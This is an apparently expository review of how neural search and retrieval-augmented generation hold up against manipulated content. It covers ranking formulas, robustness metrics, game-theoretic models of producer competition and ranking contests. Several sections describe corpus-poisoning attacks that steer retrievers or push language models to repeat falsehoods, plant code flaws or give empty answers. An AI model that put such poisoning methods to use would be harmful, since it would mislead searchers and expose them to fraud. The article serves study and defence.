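# Robustness and reliability of neural search under adversarial content

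## How neural search works and what it means to trust it

Neural search, or neural retrieval, uses a trained neural network to judge which documents fit a query, rather than relying only on a count of matching words. Web search engines use it, and so do AI assistants that look things up before they answer. The network learns from examples of queries and the documents that fit them. Once in use, it also has to judge documents from anyone who can publish, and some of those people write for the network more than for the reader, such as shops that want a higher ranking and fraudsters looking for victims. A system is robust if its results still deserve trust under those conditions, and robustness varies a good deal from one part of the system to another.

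### One query, step by step

Large search systems almost always handle a query in two stages (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval*). First, a fast and fairly crude method searches the whole corpus, the collection of documents, which can number in the billions, and selects a few hundred or a thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model called the re-ranker then puts them in order.

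The classic fast method is word matching, and its best-known formula is BM25. For every word that the query and a document share, BM25 adds this amount to the document's score:

IDF × f (k₁ + 1) / ( f + k₁ (1 − b + b × L / A) )

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and A is the average document length in the corpus. The constant k₁ is usually between 1.2 and 2.0, and b between 0.5 and 0.8. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for rarer words. For a word that occurs in n of N documents, it is log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). In a corpus of a million documents, a word that occurs in ten of them weighs about five times as much as one that occurs in 100,000. Repeating a word adds less and less to the score. With k₁ at 1.2 and a document of average length, ten occurrences contribute just under twice as much as one, and a thousand contribute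 less than 2.2 times as much. This limits how much web spammers can gain from their old trick of stuffing a page with keywords.

BM25 ignores meaning. A help page headed "Restoring access after a forgotten password" is what the searcher needs, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the query. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, call this the vocabulary mismatch problem.

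A dense retriever avoids this problem by turning texts into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model converts each document into one vector in advance, and the system stores it. When a query arrives, the model converts it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents whose vectors are closest. Training moves the vectors of a query and a relevant document closer together and pushes others apart. Early dense retrievers used small models such as Google's BERT, while many of the strongest now use large language models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the retrievers that Li and colleagues tested, represents each text with 4,096 numbers.

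Two numbers are enough to show the principle. Suppose a query has the vector (0.6, 0.8), where the first number stands for "about online accounts" and the second for "about getting back in". In a real system, the individual numbers have no such clear meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by multiplying the two vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

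| Document | Words in common with the query | Vector | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help page: "Restoring access after a forgotten password" | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Locksmith: "Locked out of my car" | 4 | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Bank advertisement: "Open a savings account" | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Fraudster: "Regain your login now, call this number" | 0 | (0.69, 0.72) | 0.99 |

Without the last row, the dense retriever ranks the help page first, whereas word matching would have ranked the locksmith first. With that row included, the dense retriever ranks the fraudster's page first. It calculates the ranking without checking who wrote a page or whether it is true. Attackers can exploit this through corpus poisoning, in which they add documents whose vectors lie close to those of likely queries.

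The re-ranker works differently. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a survey of the field, put both kinds of model into one formula:

f(q, d) = g( ψ(q), φ(d), η(q, d) )

The functions ψ and φ extract features from the query q and the document d separately, η extracts features from the pair, and g turns all of them into a relevance score. A dense retriever usually omits η, so it can process the documents ahead of time. A re-ranker takes in the query and document as one text, which lets each word in one affect how the model interprets the other. This takes far more computation, so the re-ranker scores only the short list from the first stage. A hostile document that the first stage leaves out therefore never reaches the re-ranker. Likewise, if hostile documents push a legitimate one off the short list, even the most accurate re-ranker cannot restore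 it.

Searchers see either a list of links or, increasingly, a written answer. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system hands the top documents to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes this with two equations. Retrieval selects R(q, D), the k documents in corpus D that are most similar to the query q. Generation then produces the answer y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the language model and P its instructions. The model receives the documents in the same way as the question, as text to work from. A searcher who gets one fluent paragraph instead of ten links can't even compare the addresses, and has to trust that the model weighed its sources sensibly.

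### Measuring quality and measuring attacks

The standard score for a ranking is nDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. Human assessors grade how relevant documents are to a query. The score adds up the grades of the top ten results, each divided by log₂(place + 1), and divides that total by the total for the best possible order. If only one document is relevant, the score is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it comes lower.

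By this measure, neural search usually outperforms BM25, the older method. Li and colleagues tested BM25 and eight neural retrievers on 30 datasets. On MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million web passages, BM25 scored 0.22 and the best neural model 0.46. Averaged over the 13 datasets they took from BEIR, a benchmark of varied search tasks, the scores were 0.42 and 0.65. BM25 still does better on some datasets, such as Touché-2020, a set of arguments on disputed questions, where it scored 0.44 and no neural model scored above 0.36.

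Attack success rate is much less settled. It is the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, and studies define that goal differently. Liu and colleagues, in the journal version of their survey, define it as the share of target documents that rise in the ranking. Li and colleagues count an attack on a query as successful if at least one hostile document reaches the top 20. *PoisonedRAG* (2024), a much-cited attack on RAG, counts the questions to which the language model gives the attacker's chosen answer, regardless of how documents rank. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), on AI systems that write program code, requires both that the poisoned example reaches the model and that the model's code contains the planted security flaw, because the example can reach the model without producing the flaw. In *RAGuard* (2026), the hostile document must outrank the correct one and also mislead the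 model. *ToxicRAG* (2026) excludes questions for which the model already gave the attacker's answer before the attack, a sensible correction that many success rates lack.

As a result, reported success rates differ widely, even on questions from the same dataset. On Natural Questions, *PoisonedRAG* reports a success rate of 97%, while *RAGuard* reports 10% for an undefended retriever. The two papers also use different attacks, retrievers and amounts of poison, so the gap does not show which system is safer.

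Even under a fixed definition, an attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows how the answers were scored. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) saved a language model's answers to 100 questions under attack, with and without a defence called TrustRAG, and scored the same answers in two ways. When they counted every answer that contained the attacker's target phrase, the attack succeeded 60 times without the defence and 60 times with it. When a second language model judged whether each answer endorsed the target, the counts were 35 and 11. Many of the defended answers had mentioned the false claim in order to question it.

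### What robustness means

Liu and colleagues give the definition that much of the field now uses. Take a search model and measure its average quality on an ordinary test set, looking only at the top K places, since users seldom look further. Then measure it again on an altered test set. The model is robust if the two averages differ by no more than a threshold δ:

| quality on original set − quality on altered set | ≤ δ

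A model whose nDCG@10 drops from 0.60 to 0.56 is robust at δ = 0.05 but not at δ = 0.03. There is no correct δ. Liu and colleagues let it depend on the application, and a medical search service would presumably tolerate a smaller drop than a recipe site.

The survey divides robustness into three branches. One of them, variation between queries, concerns ordinary conditions. A good average score can hide queries on which the system fails badly, so this branch requires the variance of the scores to stay below δ. The journal version adds a similar measure for documents called retrievability, which is how many plausible queries bring a given document into the top K, because a producer loses out when no query retrieves their page, even if the average is good.

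Out-of-distribution robustness is the branch that deals with unfamiliar data, such as a new subject, a new kind of document or a new way of asking. Such data is common. Liu and colleagues cite a Google figure that 15% of each day's searches are new to the company.

Adversarial robustness concerns documents made to deceive. The altered test set is the original plus a batch of these documents, which the studies in the survey generally limit to 10% of the original number.

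The boundaries between the branches are not firm. *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose scheme the survey builds on, treats a misspelt query as an attack, while Liu and colleagues class altered queries as unfamiliar data. The arithmetic is the same under either label, but the likely frequency differs because people often mistype without an attacker's involvement.

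More seriously, the definition can miss the harm. Suppose a query has one relevant document, ranked first, and a fraudster's page enters at second place. nDCG@10 stays at 1, so the difference is zero and the system counts as perfectly robust. The example is realistic, since the average query in MS MARCO has 1.1 relevant passages. Quality scores penalise the loss of good documents but don't measure how bad the others are. This is a good reason to report attack success rates as well, even though they are inconsistent.

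### What an attacker knows, does and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can compute which word changes would raise a document's score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. According to Liu and colleagues, attackers usually get around this by sending many queries, training a substitute model on the returned rankings, and attacking the substitute in the hope that the attack also works on the real target. Li and colleagues point out that if the substitute is a poor copy, the attack fails and the target looks safer than it is. Some attacks fall between these two types, because some companies sell access to the vectors their model computes but keep the model private.

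As for what attackers do, they can edit a document that is already in the corpus or add new ones. Liu and colleagues write the editing case as a trade-off. The attacker looks for a change p to document d that makes

K − rank(d with p) + λ × similarity(d, d with p)

as large as possible. The first part improves as the document climbs. The second keeps the altered text close to the original, so that neither readers nor spam filters notice, and λ sets how much that matters. Researchers check the disguise with spam detectors, grammar checkers and human judges. Work on added documents often drops the disguise, and some of the texts that Li and colleagues generated are 50-token jumbles of word fragments in several languages, which no reader would take for prose. A few attacks reach further back and plant documents in the training data. That is a different kind of access from the one an ordinary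 website owner has.

Attacks on search have several aims. The most familiar is promotion, and its opposite is demotion, which pushes a rival or a critic down the ranking. With RAG, the aim may be to get the model to repeat a falsehood to the user or to make the results useless. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that make the model give polite, fluent replies that contain no useful information, which are harder to notice than outright refusals. Tran and colleagues add attacks that skew answers against a demographic group and attempts to extract private documents from the corpus, though extraction is a problem of secrecy more than of ranking.

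### From web spam to a research field

Deceptive documents are much older than neural search. The first international workshop on adversarial information retrieval on the web, AIRWeb, met in 2005, and a survey of more than 100 pages, *Adversarial web search*, followed in 2011. *Led to Mislead* (2026), a paper on attacks against neural rankers, still cites both. Spammers at the time stuffed pages with keywords or built networks of links. Such tricks can also work on neural models, but Liu and colleagues do not consider them much of a threat because they are easy to detect using statistics on word use.

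Neural ranking raised the question of robustness again. In 2021, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences compared the new models with BM25 and other older methods on five tasks: variation between queries, new query types, new corpora, altered queries and manipulated documents. They found "no simple answer". The neural models were less robust in most cases, though some were more robust on two of the five tasks. The models in the study date from BERT's generation or earlier, so its findings do not carry over to current retrievers.

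Liu and colleagues at the same academy, with Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam, released their survey as a preprint in July 2024. *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* published the final version online in November 2025, as part of its 2026 volume. Evangelos Kanoulas, also at Amsterdam, leads a research programme on the "Robustness & Reliability of Neural Retrieval Systems". It covers a wider range of problems than most, including corpus poisoning, typing errors, speech recognition errors, badly scanned historical documents and queries containing "not". Kanoulas plans a common evaluation for all of these. The study by Li and colleagues comes from this group.

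SIGIR, the field's main conference, has since held workshops on the subject. Liu, Nachimovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-IR @ SIGIR 2025*, proposed the first workshop on robust information retrieval, which took place in Padua in July 2025. Its organisers brought together Chinese research on attacks and research from the Technion in Israel on competitive search, where producers revise their documents in response to their rankings. VulGen, held in Melbourne a year later, covered weaknesses of generative systems used for search. Its organisers, Sun, Allawati and colleagues (2026), admit that the concept of vulnerability "still remains unclear". They count as vulnerabilities attacks on a system, harm that a system does to its users, and the bias of language models towards machine-written text. *SynthIR* (2026), a workshop at the same conference, dealt with search in a mixture of human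 and synthetic documents.

### Whose trust, and on what evidence

Searchers want answers they can act on. Producers, meaning anyone whose documents compete for a place in the results, want a fair chance of being found, and some depend on it for their income. Search companies set and change the rules, and their defences can hurt honest producers whose pages resemble spam. Criminals need victims to find them through search. Investigators also search, often through seized files or criminal forums whose writers had good reason to obscure their meaning. A change that helps one of these parties can harm another, and no single study covers them all.

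Researchers can prove mathematically where competition between producers must lead under stated assumptions, such as whether rankings ever settle down, but they can't prove that real producers behave as assumed. Ranking competitions test those assumptions by having people or language models revise documents over several rounds, though these contests are smaller and shorter than competition on the web. Researchers can also measure exposure, the attention a document can expect from its position, to find how unevenly a ranking spreads attention. Whether the unevenness is unfair depends on what each producer deserved, which can't be settled by measurement.

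Stress tests are the most repeatable evidence because the researcher makes one known change and observes the fall in quality, but they do not measure how often that change occurs in real use. A laboratory attack proves that a particular model has a weakness. With white-box access, it approximates the worst case, but it does not measure how many criminals attempt such attacks. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, since the next method may work. Defences call for the same caution because researchers usually test them against existing attacks. The exception is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit, which gives no protection beyond that limit.

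Regulators can demand internal documents and testimony that academics cannot get, but their cases concern the conduct of particular companies, often years earlier, and are decided on legal questions. Audits and incident reports cover live search as people use it, but they rarely show which component failed, and incident reports include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Studies of investigators' tools have the hardest measurement problem, because someone must have read every document to know how much a search missed.

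## What theory says when producers write for the ranking

Most search systems, neural or otherwise, follow the probability ranking principle, which the information scientist Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. It says that a system should list documents in descending order of their probability of being relevant, and use everything it knows to estimate that probability. Suppose one page has an 80% chance of being relevant and another has a 50% chance, and second place counts for 0.63 as much as first, as in nDCG@10. Putting the likelier page first gives an expected score of 0.8 + 0.63 × 0.5, or about 1.12. The reverse order gives 0.5 + 0.63 × 0.8, or about 1.00. Any list that departs from descending order contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them raises the expected score.

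The argument requires that a searcher's benefit dep
 only on relevance, that all searchers value it alike, and that the relevance of one document not depend on the others in the list. The documents must also stay the same whatever the ranking, a condition that usually went unstated.

*Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) gives an example of how that condition fails. A page covers topic A, which many pages cover, and topic B, which no other page does. The page ranks poorly for A, so its producer cuts the part on B to make the page more focused. People who search for B then find nothing, even though the producer did not cheat and each ranking was the best possible one for the documents that existed at the time. A ranking function therefore helps to shape the corpus it ranks. Kurland and Tennenholtz conclude that the usual ways of building and testing search systems are incomplete,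 because both use a frozen collection of documents and ignore how producers respond. Even BM25's reward for repeated query words is harder to justify once producers repeat them to rank higher.

### A game between two producers

The proof came earlier, in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017), which treats search as a game between producers. Each producer chooses whether to write about one topic or about two in equal parts. Searchers send queries on single topics, in proportions that every producer knows. The ranking function sets each document's chance of coming first, and only the producer of the first-ranked document receives a payoff. That payoff is 1 if the document is devoted to the query's topic. If the document splits its space between that topic and another, the payoff is c, between 0 and 1, because the searcher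 has to pick out the useful half. The paper assumes that the producer's payoff equals the searcher's benefit, so the sum of the payoffs measures how well search serves its users.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no producer can gain by changing only their own. The paper compares ranking functions by their price of anarchy, which is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 is ideal.

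In the paper's small example, two thirds of queries concern one topic, here called prices, and one third concern another, repairs. The table lists what producers A and B earn under the probability ranking principle when c is 0.8.

| A's page | B's page | A earns | B earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Prices | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Prices | Both topics | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Prices | Repairs | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
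| Both topics | Both topics | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Both topics | Repairs | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Repairs | Repairs | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

If both write about prices, a producer who switches to repairs still earns 0.33, and one who switches to covering both topics earns 0.27, so neither has a reason to move. This is an equilibrium in which searchers with a question about repairs find nothing. The price of anarchy is 1 / 0.67, or 1.5. The split between prices and repairs, with its perfect total, is also an equilibrium, but only because repairs draw exactly a third of queries. If they drew slightly less, both producers would write about prices.

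Ben Basat and colleagues then change only the ranking function. When a prices page competes with a two-topic page on a prices query, the two-topic page now ranks first with probability 1 − 3c / (2(1 + c)), which is one third when c is 0.8. The prices page then has a payoff of 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44, and the two-topic page has a payoff of 0.8 × (2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3), which is also 0.44. If both producers write about prices, either can raise their payoff from 0.33 to 0.44 by adding repairs, so the bad equilibrium disappears. The perfect split disappears for the same reason. In one new equilibrium, one producer writes about prices and the other about both topics, for a total payoff of 0.89. In another, each producer chooses at random, writing about prices with probability 2/7 and about both topics otherwise, for a total of 0.83. The price of anarchy falls to 1.21.

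The paper calls the equilibrium without random choices optimal, but its total is 2c / (1 + c), which is close to 1 only when c is. The total of 0.89 is also less than the 0.93 that the same two pages would produce under the probability ranking principle. But under that principle the two-topic page would earn only 0.27, so its producer would drop repairs and the two pages would not both exist. Randomizing the ranking gives some searchers a slightly worse first result but keeps repairs in the corpus.

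This advantage disappears if every page covers one topic and all producers write equally well, because no ranking function can then guarantee a better price of anarchy than the principle does. The same is true of two-topic pages when c is at most 1/3. When producers differ in skill, the principle can lose up to half of the achievable benefit. Suppose a generalist writes well about two topics, and a specialist knows only one of them and writes about it almost as well. If the specialist's topic is marginally the generalist's best, the generalist takes first place there, the specialist earns nothing, and nobody covers the other topic properly. With two producers, ranking the pages by coin toss whenever the weaker one has at least 68% of the better one's quality improves the bound on the price of anarchy from 2 to 1.683.

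### When edits settle and when they cycle

An equilibrium matters in practice only if producers reach it. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, studied the route, using a model closer to dense retrieval, with documents and the query as points in one space. Each producer has a page they would prefer to publish and earns

chance of coming first − λ × distance from the preferred page

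where λ sets how much they mind rewriting it. Producers take turns, and each may make any edit that raises their payoff. The process has converged when nobody can gain more than some tiny amount ε.

Under the probability ranking principle, the page nearest the query always ranks first, and producers often never stop rewriting their pages. Suppose two producers both prefer a page at 0 on a line, the query is at 1, distance is the square of the gap, and λ is 1. At first, each has an even chance of first place and earns 0.5. One moves to 0.1, takes first place and earns 0.99. The other then moves to 0.2 and earns 0.96. They keep overtaking each other until first place is hardly worth the rewriting: at 0.9, the leader earns only 0.19. One of them gives up and returns to 0. The other then moves back too, since a page at 0.1 is now enough to win, and the race starts again. Madmon and colleagues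 saw this cycle in most of their simulated contests under the principle. The searchers' benefit rose almost to its maximum during each race and fell sharply afterwards.

The cause is the all-or-nothing prize, so Madmon and colleagues tried two gentler rules. Softmax gives each page a chance of first place proportional to e^(−β × distance from the query), where a larger β makes the rule more like winner-takes-all. The linear rule starts from equal chances and adds or subtracts an amount proportional to the gap between a page's distance and the average distance of its rivals. The difference is easiest to see with two pages at distances 0.1 and 0.3:

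| Rule | Chance that the nearer page comes first | Do edits settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ranking principle | 100% | Often not |
| Softmax, β = 5 | 73% | In every simulation, but a cycle is possible |
| Linear, steepest slope allowed | 60% | Always |

The softmax counterexample is a cycle of four edits, each of which moves a document by 1/64 of the width of the space. Under the linear rule, editing provably converges. The proof uses a potential, a number that rises with every edit by exactly what the editing producer gains. The potential has a maximum, and each edit raises it by more than ε, so the edits must eventually stop. Each producer ends up at a fixed point between their preferred page and the query, whatever the others do.

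The linear rule's drawback is that it gives weak pages a lot of attention. Its slope can be at most 1/n for n producers, because each page's chance of coming first must stay between 0 and 1. With ten producers, a perfect page among nine useless ones would come first only 20% of the time. Madmon and colleagues therefore recommend the rule for niches with few competitors. A later paper by the same group, *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024), widens the choice of rules by assuming more about the producers. If each producer's average payoff eventually matches what the best fixed page would have earned in hindsight, the producers reach a stable state under any rule that makes a page's share of exposure proportional to a concave function of its distance. Softmax uses an exponential function, which is convex, so the guarantee does not cover it.

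AI answers are harder to stabilise. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models an answer as the average of the k documents nearest to the question, mixed with the language model's existing knowledge. Producers compete for citations, which go to pages close to the answer, but the answer itself shifts as they edit their pages. The linear rule still guarantees convergence if the answer draws on every producer's page, but not if it uses only the top few, as RAG normally does. In simulations with five producers, the competition almost never converged when citation was winner-takes-all.

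A rule that lets producers settle does not always serve searchers well. In the simulations of ranked search, softmax with β at 5 or 10 benefited searchers more over the long run than the probability ranking principle did. For AI answers, Dekel and colleagues found that winner-takes-all citation mostly produced more relevant answers and citations than the linear rule or softmax with β at 1, even though producers kept rewriting. All that rewriting left producers worse off.

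### Rankings that reward variety

If competition makes pages alike, rewarding pages for being different is an obvious remedy. In *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) tested two established methods of doing this. A query has several aspects, such as price and colour for "iphone", and each aspect is a point in the same space as the documents. Both methods fill the list from the top and weigh a page's average relevance against a bonus. xQuAD gives the bonus for covering aspects that the pages above have neglected, while xMMR gives it for differing from the most similar page above. A producer can benefit from any place in the list, and the benefit equals what the searcher gains from the page in that place.

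Under xQuAD, surprisingly, if the aspects lie symmetrically around their average, every producer's best move is to publish the average page, whatever the others do. For example, say price lies at 0 and colour at 1, and searchers care about them equally. A first page at 0.5 leaves the same amount of each aspect uncovered, so the best second page is also at 0.5. The corpus is stable but has no variety. If interest is instead split three quarters for price and one quarter for colour, there is no equilibrium with three producers.

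With xMMR, a page identical to a higher-ranked one earns nothing, so any equilibrium contains different pages. An equilibrium always exists with two producers but may not with three, even when the aspects are symmetric. Without one, the producers would keep rewriting their pages.

Reinman and colleagues propose filling each place in the ranking with the page that would add most to the searcher's benefit there. They prove that this guarantees an equilibrium, and in simulations with up to ten producers, the edits always reached it. In the case with unequal interest, the first producer's page lands at 0.25 under their formula and the second's at 0.75, so the second serves the people the first neglected. A third producer would do best at 0.25 again.

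The coverage version still makes all pages identical when aspects are symmetric, and the search company loses the weight that balanced relevance against variety. For producers, the most serious drawback is how the method breaks ties. The proof relies on a fixed order of producers, which the paper suggests could reflect outside factors such as PageRank, a score based on links. In the equilibrium it constructs, each producer's place in the results is their place in that order. With the pages at 0.25 and 0.75, the first producer earns 0.81 and the second 0.15. The second cannot win first place by publishing the same page as the first, because the fixed order breaks the tie in the first producer's favor. Random tie-breaking might be fairer, but Reinman and colleagues leave it to future work.

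### How far the assumptions hold

All of these models assume that producers know how the ranking works. Madmon and colleagues defend this assumption for niche markets, where a few experts know their audience and the platform well. On the open web, search companies keep their ranking functions secret. Kurland and Tennenholtz point out that producers can then learn only from past rankings, so they copy whatever ranked well. The convergence proofs cover only edits that raise the producer's payoff, but a producer who is guessing will also make edits that lower it. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less-informed producers would make the system more stable.

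The assumption that producers gain exactly what searchers gain is weaker still. Ben Basat and colleagues and Reinman and colleagues both rely on it, but Kurland and Tennenholtz say that it is "obviously not the case in practical settings". For example, a shop earns money from a sale whether or not its page was the most helpful one. Madmon and colleagues drop the assumption. In their simulations with the linear and softmax rules, changes that helped producers tended to hurt searchers, and vice versa.

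Most of the models also cover one query at a time, although a real page competes for hundreds. The game with prices and repairs is an exception. It shows that competition for a popular query can destroy the answer to a rare one, which a model with a single query could not show. Haya Nachimovsky and colleagues have studied producers who compete for several queries that express the same need. According to Reinman and colleagues, that study found that producers imitate past winners, as they do with one query. Queries that express different needs could reward conflicting changes to the same page, but that case has been studied much less.

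### When a producer gains by deceiving

None of these models includes a producer who profits from misleading the reader. Kurland and Tennenholtz exclude spam, and Reinman and colleagues consider only harmless edits. Ben Basat and colleagues say their analysis holds for any search engine optimisation, legitimate or not, but their payoffs rule out profitable fraud. If a fraudster publishes the only page on repairs, the model gives a perfect total of 1, even though a third of searchers are sent to a scam. The price-of-anarchy figures therefore do not hold when fraud is profitable. The case for randomised ranking fails too, at least without a way to filter out fraud first, because a rule that sometimes promotes the weaker page will sometimes promote the fraudster's.

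The convergence result for the linear rule still holds, because it requires only that producers want exposure and dislike rewriting. The proof works even if one producer values exposure far more than another. Fraudsters probably have little attachment to any particular text, so their λ is low. Suppose again that both preferred pages are at 0 and the query is at 1, and that an honest producer has a λ of 0.5 and a fraudster has one of 0.05. By the formula of Madmon and colleagues, the honest page settles at 0.5 and the fraudulent one at 0.91. From then on, the fraudster comes first 62% of the time. The theorem guarantees convergence but, unlike a certificate, does not limit what an attacker can achieve.

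Reinman and colleagues' guarantee fails entirely because its proof requires each producer's payoff to equal the searcher's benefit. Rewarding novelty is also risky, because an invented claim can more easily differ from everything ranked above it than a true one can.

Kurland and Tennenholtz's broader argument, that rankings change the corpus, applies more strongly to deceivers than to honest producers. They warn that a false page near the top can spread its content because other producers imitate pages that rank well. *Driving the Herd* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2021) showed in ranking competitions that a search engine could steer what participants wrote, and raised the concern that document authors would exploit the same effect. Defences also change the corpus. Removing scam pages changes what scammers write next, and a test on a frozen corpus does not include those new pages.

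## Ranking competitions between people and between language models

In a ranking competition, each participant receives a query and a starting document, rewrites the document, and sees how a ranking function ordered everyone's versions. Participants can read their rivals' texts but do not know how the ranking function works. They then rewrite again for the next round. The organisers reward high rankings, usually with course credit. Researchers chose this design because pages on the live web change for many reasons, and search engines change their rankings at the same time, so it is hard to tell which edits were responses to a ranking.

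### Students copy the winner

In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran a contest for 52 students over eight rounds and 31 queries, with five students competing for nearly every query. Most queries were commercial, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Documents were plain text of up to 150 words. LambdaMART, a non-neural method that combines many decision trees, ranked them using 25 features of the text, such as how often the query words occurred. Students could copy parts of other documents, but a full duplicate was ranked last.

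Losing students made their documents more like the winner's. Raifer and colleagues followed documents that lost at least four rounds in a row and then won. Whether these documents had started with a smaller or a larger share of the query's words than the winners, they moved towards the winners' level. The same happened with the variety of the vocabulary and the share of common words such as "the". A classifier that used only these changes to predict who would take over first place labelled 88% of documents correctly as winners or losers, compared with 75% for guessing that every document loses. But the students did more than copy, and adding query words helped them win whether or not the previous winner had used those words.

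Copying the winner makes sense for someone who knows only the past rankings. Suppose a document's score rises with the share of query words up to some unknown best level and then falls. If a student's document at 2% loses to a rival's at 6%, the best level must be above 2%, so removing query words can't help. A small step towards the winner takes the least effort of any edit that might reach the best level. Raifer and colleagues prove that if editing takes a little effort, this strategy minimises a producer's maximum regret. LambdaMART's scores do not follow such a simple curve, but the students behaved as if they did.

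Fewer documents were relevant in the later rounds, which Raifer and colleagues attributed to search engine optimisation. Their rules also contributed, because from the second round half of a document's score depended on how much it differed from the starting text, and students responded by adding irrelevant material.

### How far the rankings shifted

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) ranked the same students' documents with other functions. They compared each round's ranking with the next, counting how many pairs of documents swapped places and how often the top-ranked document changed. Some of their measures gave more weight to swaps that followed tiny edits, since users may distrust a ranking that changes because of a few words.

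For a linear function, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, there is a simple limit:

change in score ≤ length of the weight vector × size of the edit

In the contest data, stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, produced steadier rankings for both RankSVM, a linear method, and LambdaMART, which was the less stable of the two. Regularisation shortens the weight vector, so an edit changes the score less, but this alone does not prove that the ranking becomes steadier. Halving every weight also halves the score gaps between documents, so the same edit would still reverse their order. The contest data are therefore better evidence than the smaller score changes.

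Goren and colleagues conjecture that any function whose output depends less on its particular training examples will rank more steadily. They did not test neural rankers, and the students had written for a different function from the ones tested. A ranking can also be steady but poor, for example if it ignores a real improvement to a page.

### Three queries and a neural ranker

In *Competitive Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) ran a ranking competition with a neural ranker and let some students use AI writing tools. Each of the 84 students tried to write a document that ranked well for three wordings of the same query. The competition had 30 topics and ten rounds, and the bonus depended on a document's median result across the three wordings. In each game, two or three students competed against bots, most of which wrote with GPT-3.5. The students did not know about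 the bots.

Under LambdaMART, about two thirds of the documents that won any query won all three. Under the neural ranker, a version of BERT, only 7% to 9% did, and a document that won one query had an average rank of 3.4 for the others. The neural ranker was much more sensitive to the wording of the query. This makes it harder for one manipulated page to rank first across a topic, but two people who word the same question differently can get different top results.

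Students copied past winners less when they had AI tools. Documents written without AI were much more similar to the previous round's texts than documents written with it. Of the 44 prompts that students shared, 24 included at least one recent winning document. At least three of five judges considered the text valid, meaning neither spam nor stuffed with keywords, for 89% of the documents written with AI and 85% of the others.

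### Language models as competitors

A contest between people must be rerun for every new ranking function. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) replaced the students with language models, which can play as many games as a researcher has the resources to run. Their simulator gives each model the query, its current document and the recent rankings, and prompts it for a new version of the document. A typical competition had 30 queries, 30 rounds and four or five players. The players were small models from 2024, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. All players in a competition used the same model and differed only in their assigned characters, such as a student or a professional editor.

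Mordo and colleagues compared two of these competitions with a seven-round contest between students. All three used the same neural ranker and four players per query. The models copied winners, as the students did, and their documents were more alike than the students'. The students still had 3.8 distinct documents out of four after seven rounds, only slightly more than the models' 3.75 and 3.6. Copying went further in a five-player competition between Gemma models, where only about half of the documents were eventually distinct. Telling Llama not to copy made its documents more varied but also appeared to lower their quality and relevance.

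The best student in each game won 2.62 times as often as an average player, while the best model won only 1.4 times as often. Luck explains the models' figure, because the luckiest of four equally good players will on average win about 1.4 times an equal share over 30 rounds. Over seven rounds, luck alone gives about 1.8 times, so the students' figure points to real differences in skill or effort.

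AI writing does not always make a corpus more uniform. In the contests of Nachimovsky and colleagues, students with AI tools wrote their own prompts and produced more varied documents. The simulated players used the same model with nearly the same instructions, and Mordo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why the players' documents were similar. If many producers on the web use the same few models with similar prompts, the simulation may be the better guide to web content.

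### Training a writer on the ranker's feedback

The simulated players had no training for the contest. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to win, using only a ranker's ordering of documents. In the simpler version, the model writes a document for a query and then five variants of it. The ranker orders the variants, and the highest- and lowest-ranked become a training pair. In the dynamic version, the pairs come from a simulated contest between five copies of the model, so they also reflect how rivals react.

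Training uses a variant of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce this quantity for each pair:

−log σ( β log(P(best) / P₀(best)) − β log(P(worst) / P₀(worst)) )

P is the probability that the model now gives to a text, P₀ is the probability before training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β was 0.1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the quantity is 0.693. If the best text becomes twice as likely and the worst text half as likely, the quantity falls to 0.626.

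After training on 450 queries, the model played 30 rounds on each of 50 new queries. With five players, an average player wins 20% of rounds.

| Trained model | Training | Wins against other models | Best rival | Wins against untrained copies | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Variants | 29% | 20% | 58% | 17% |
| Mistral | Simulated contest | 60% | 11% | 75% | 10% |
| Gemma | Simulated contest | 34% | 19% | 54% | 15% |
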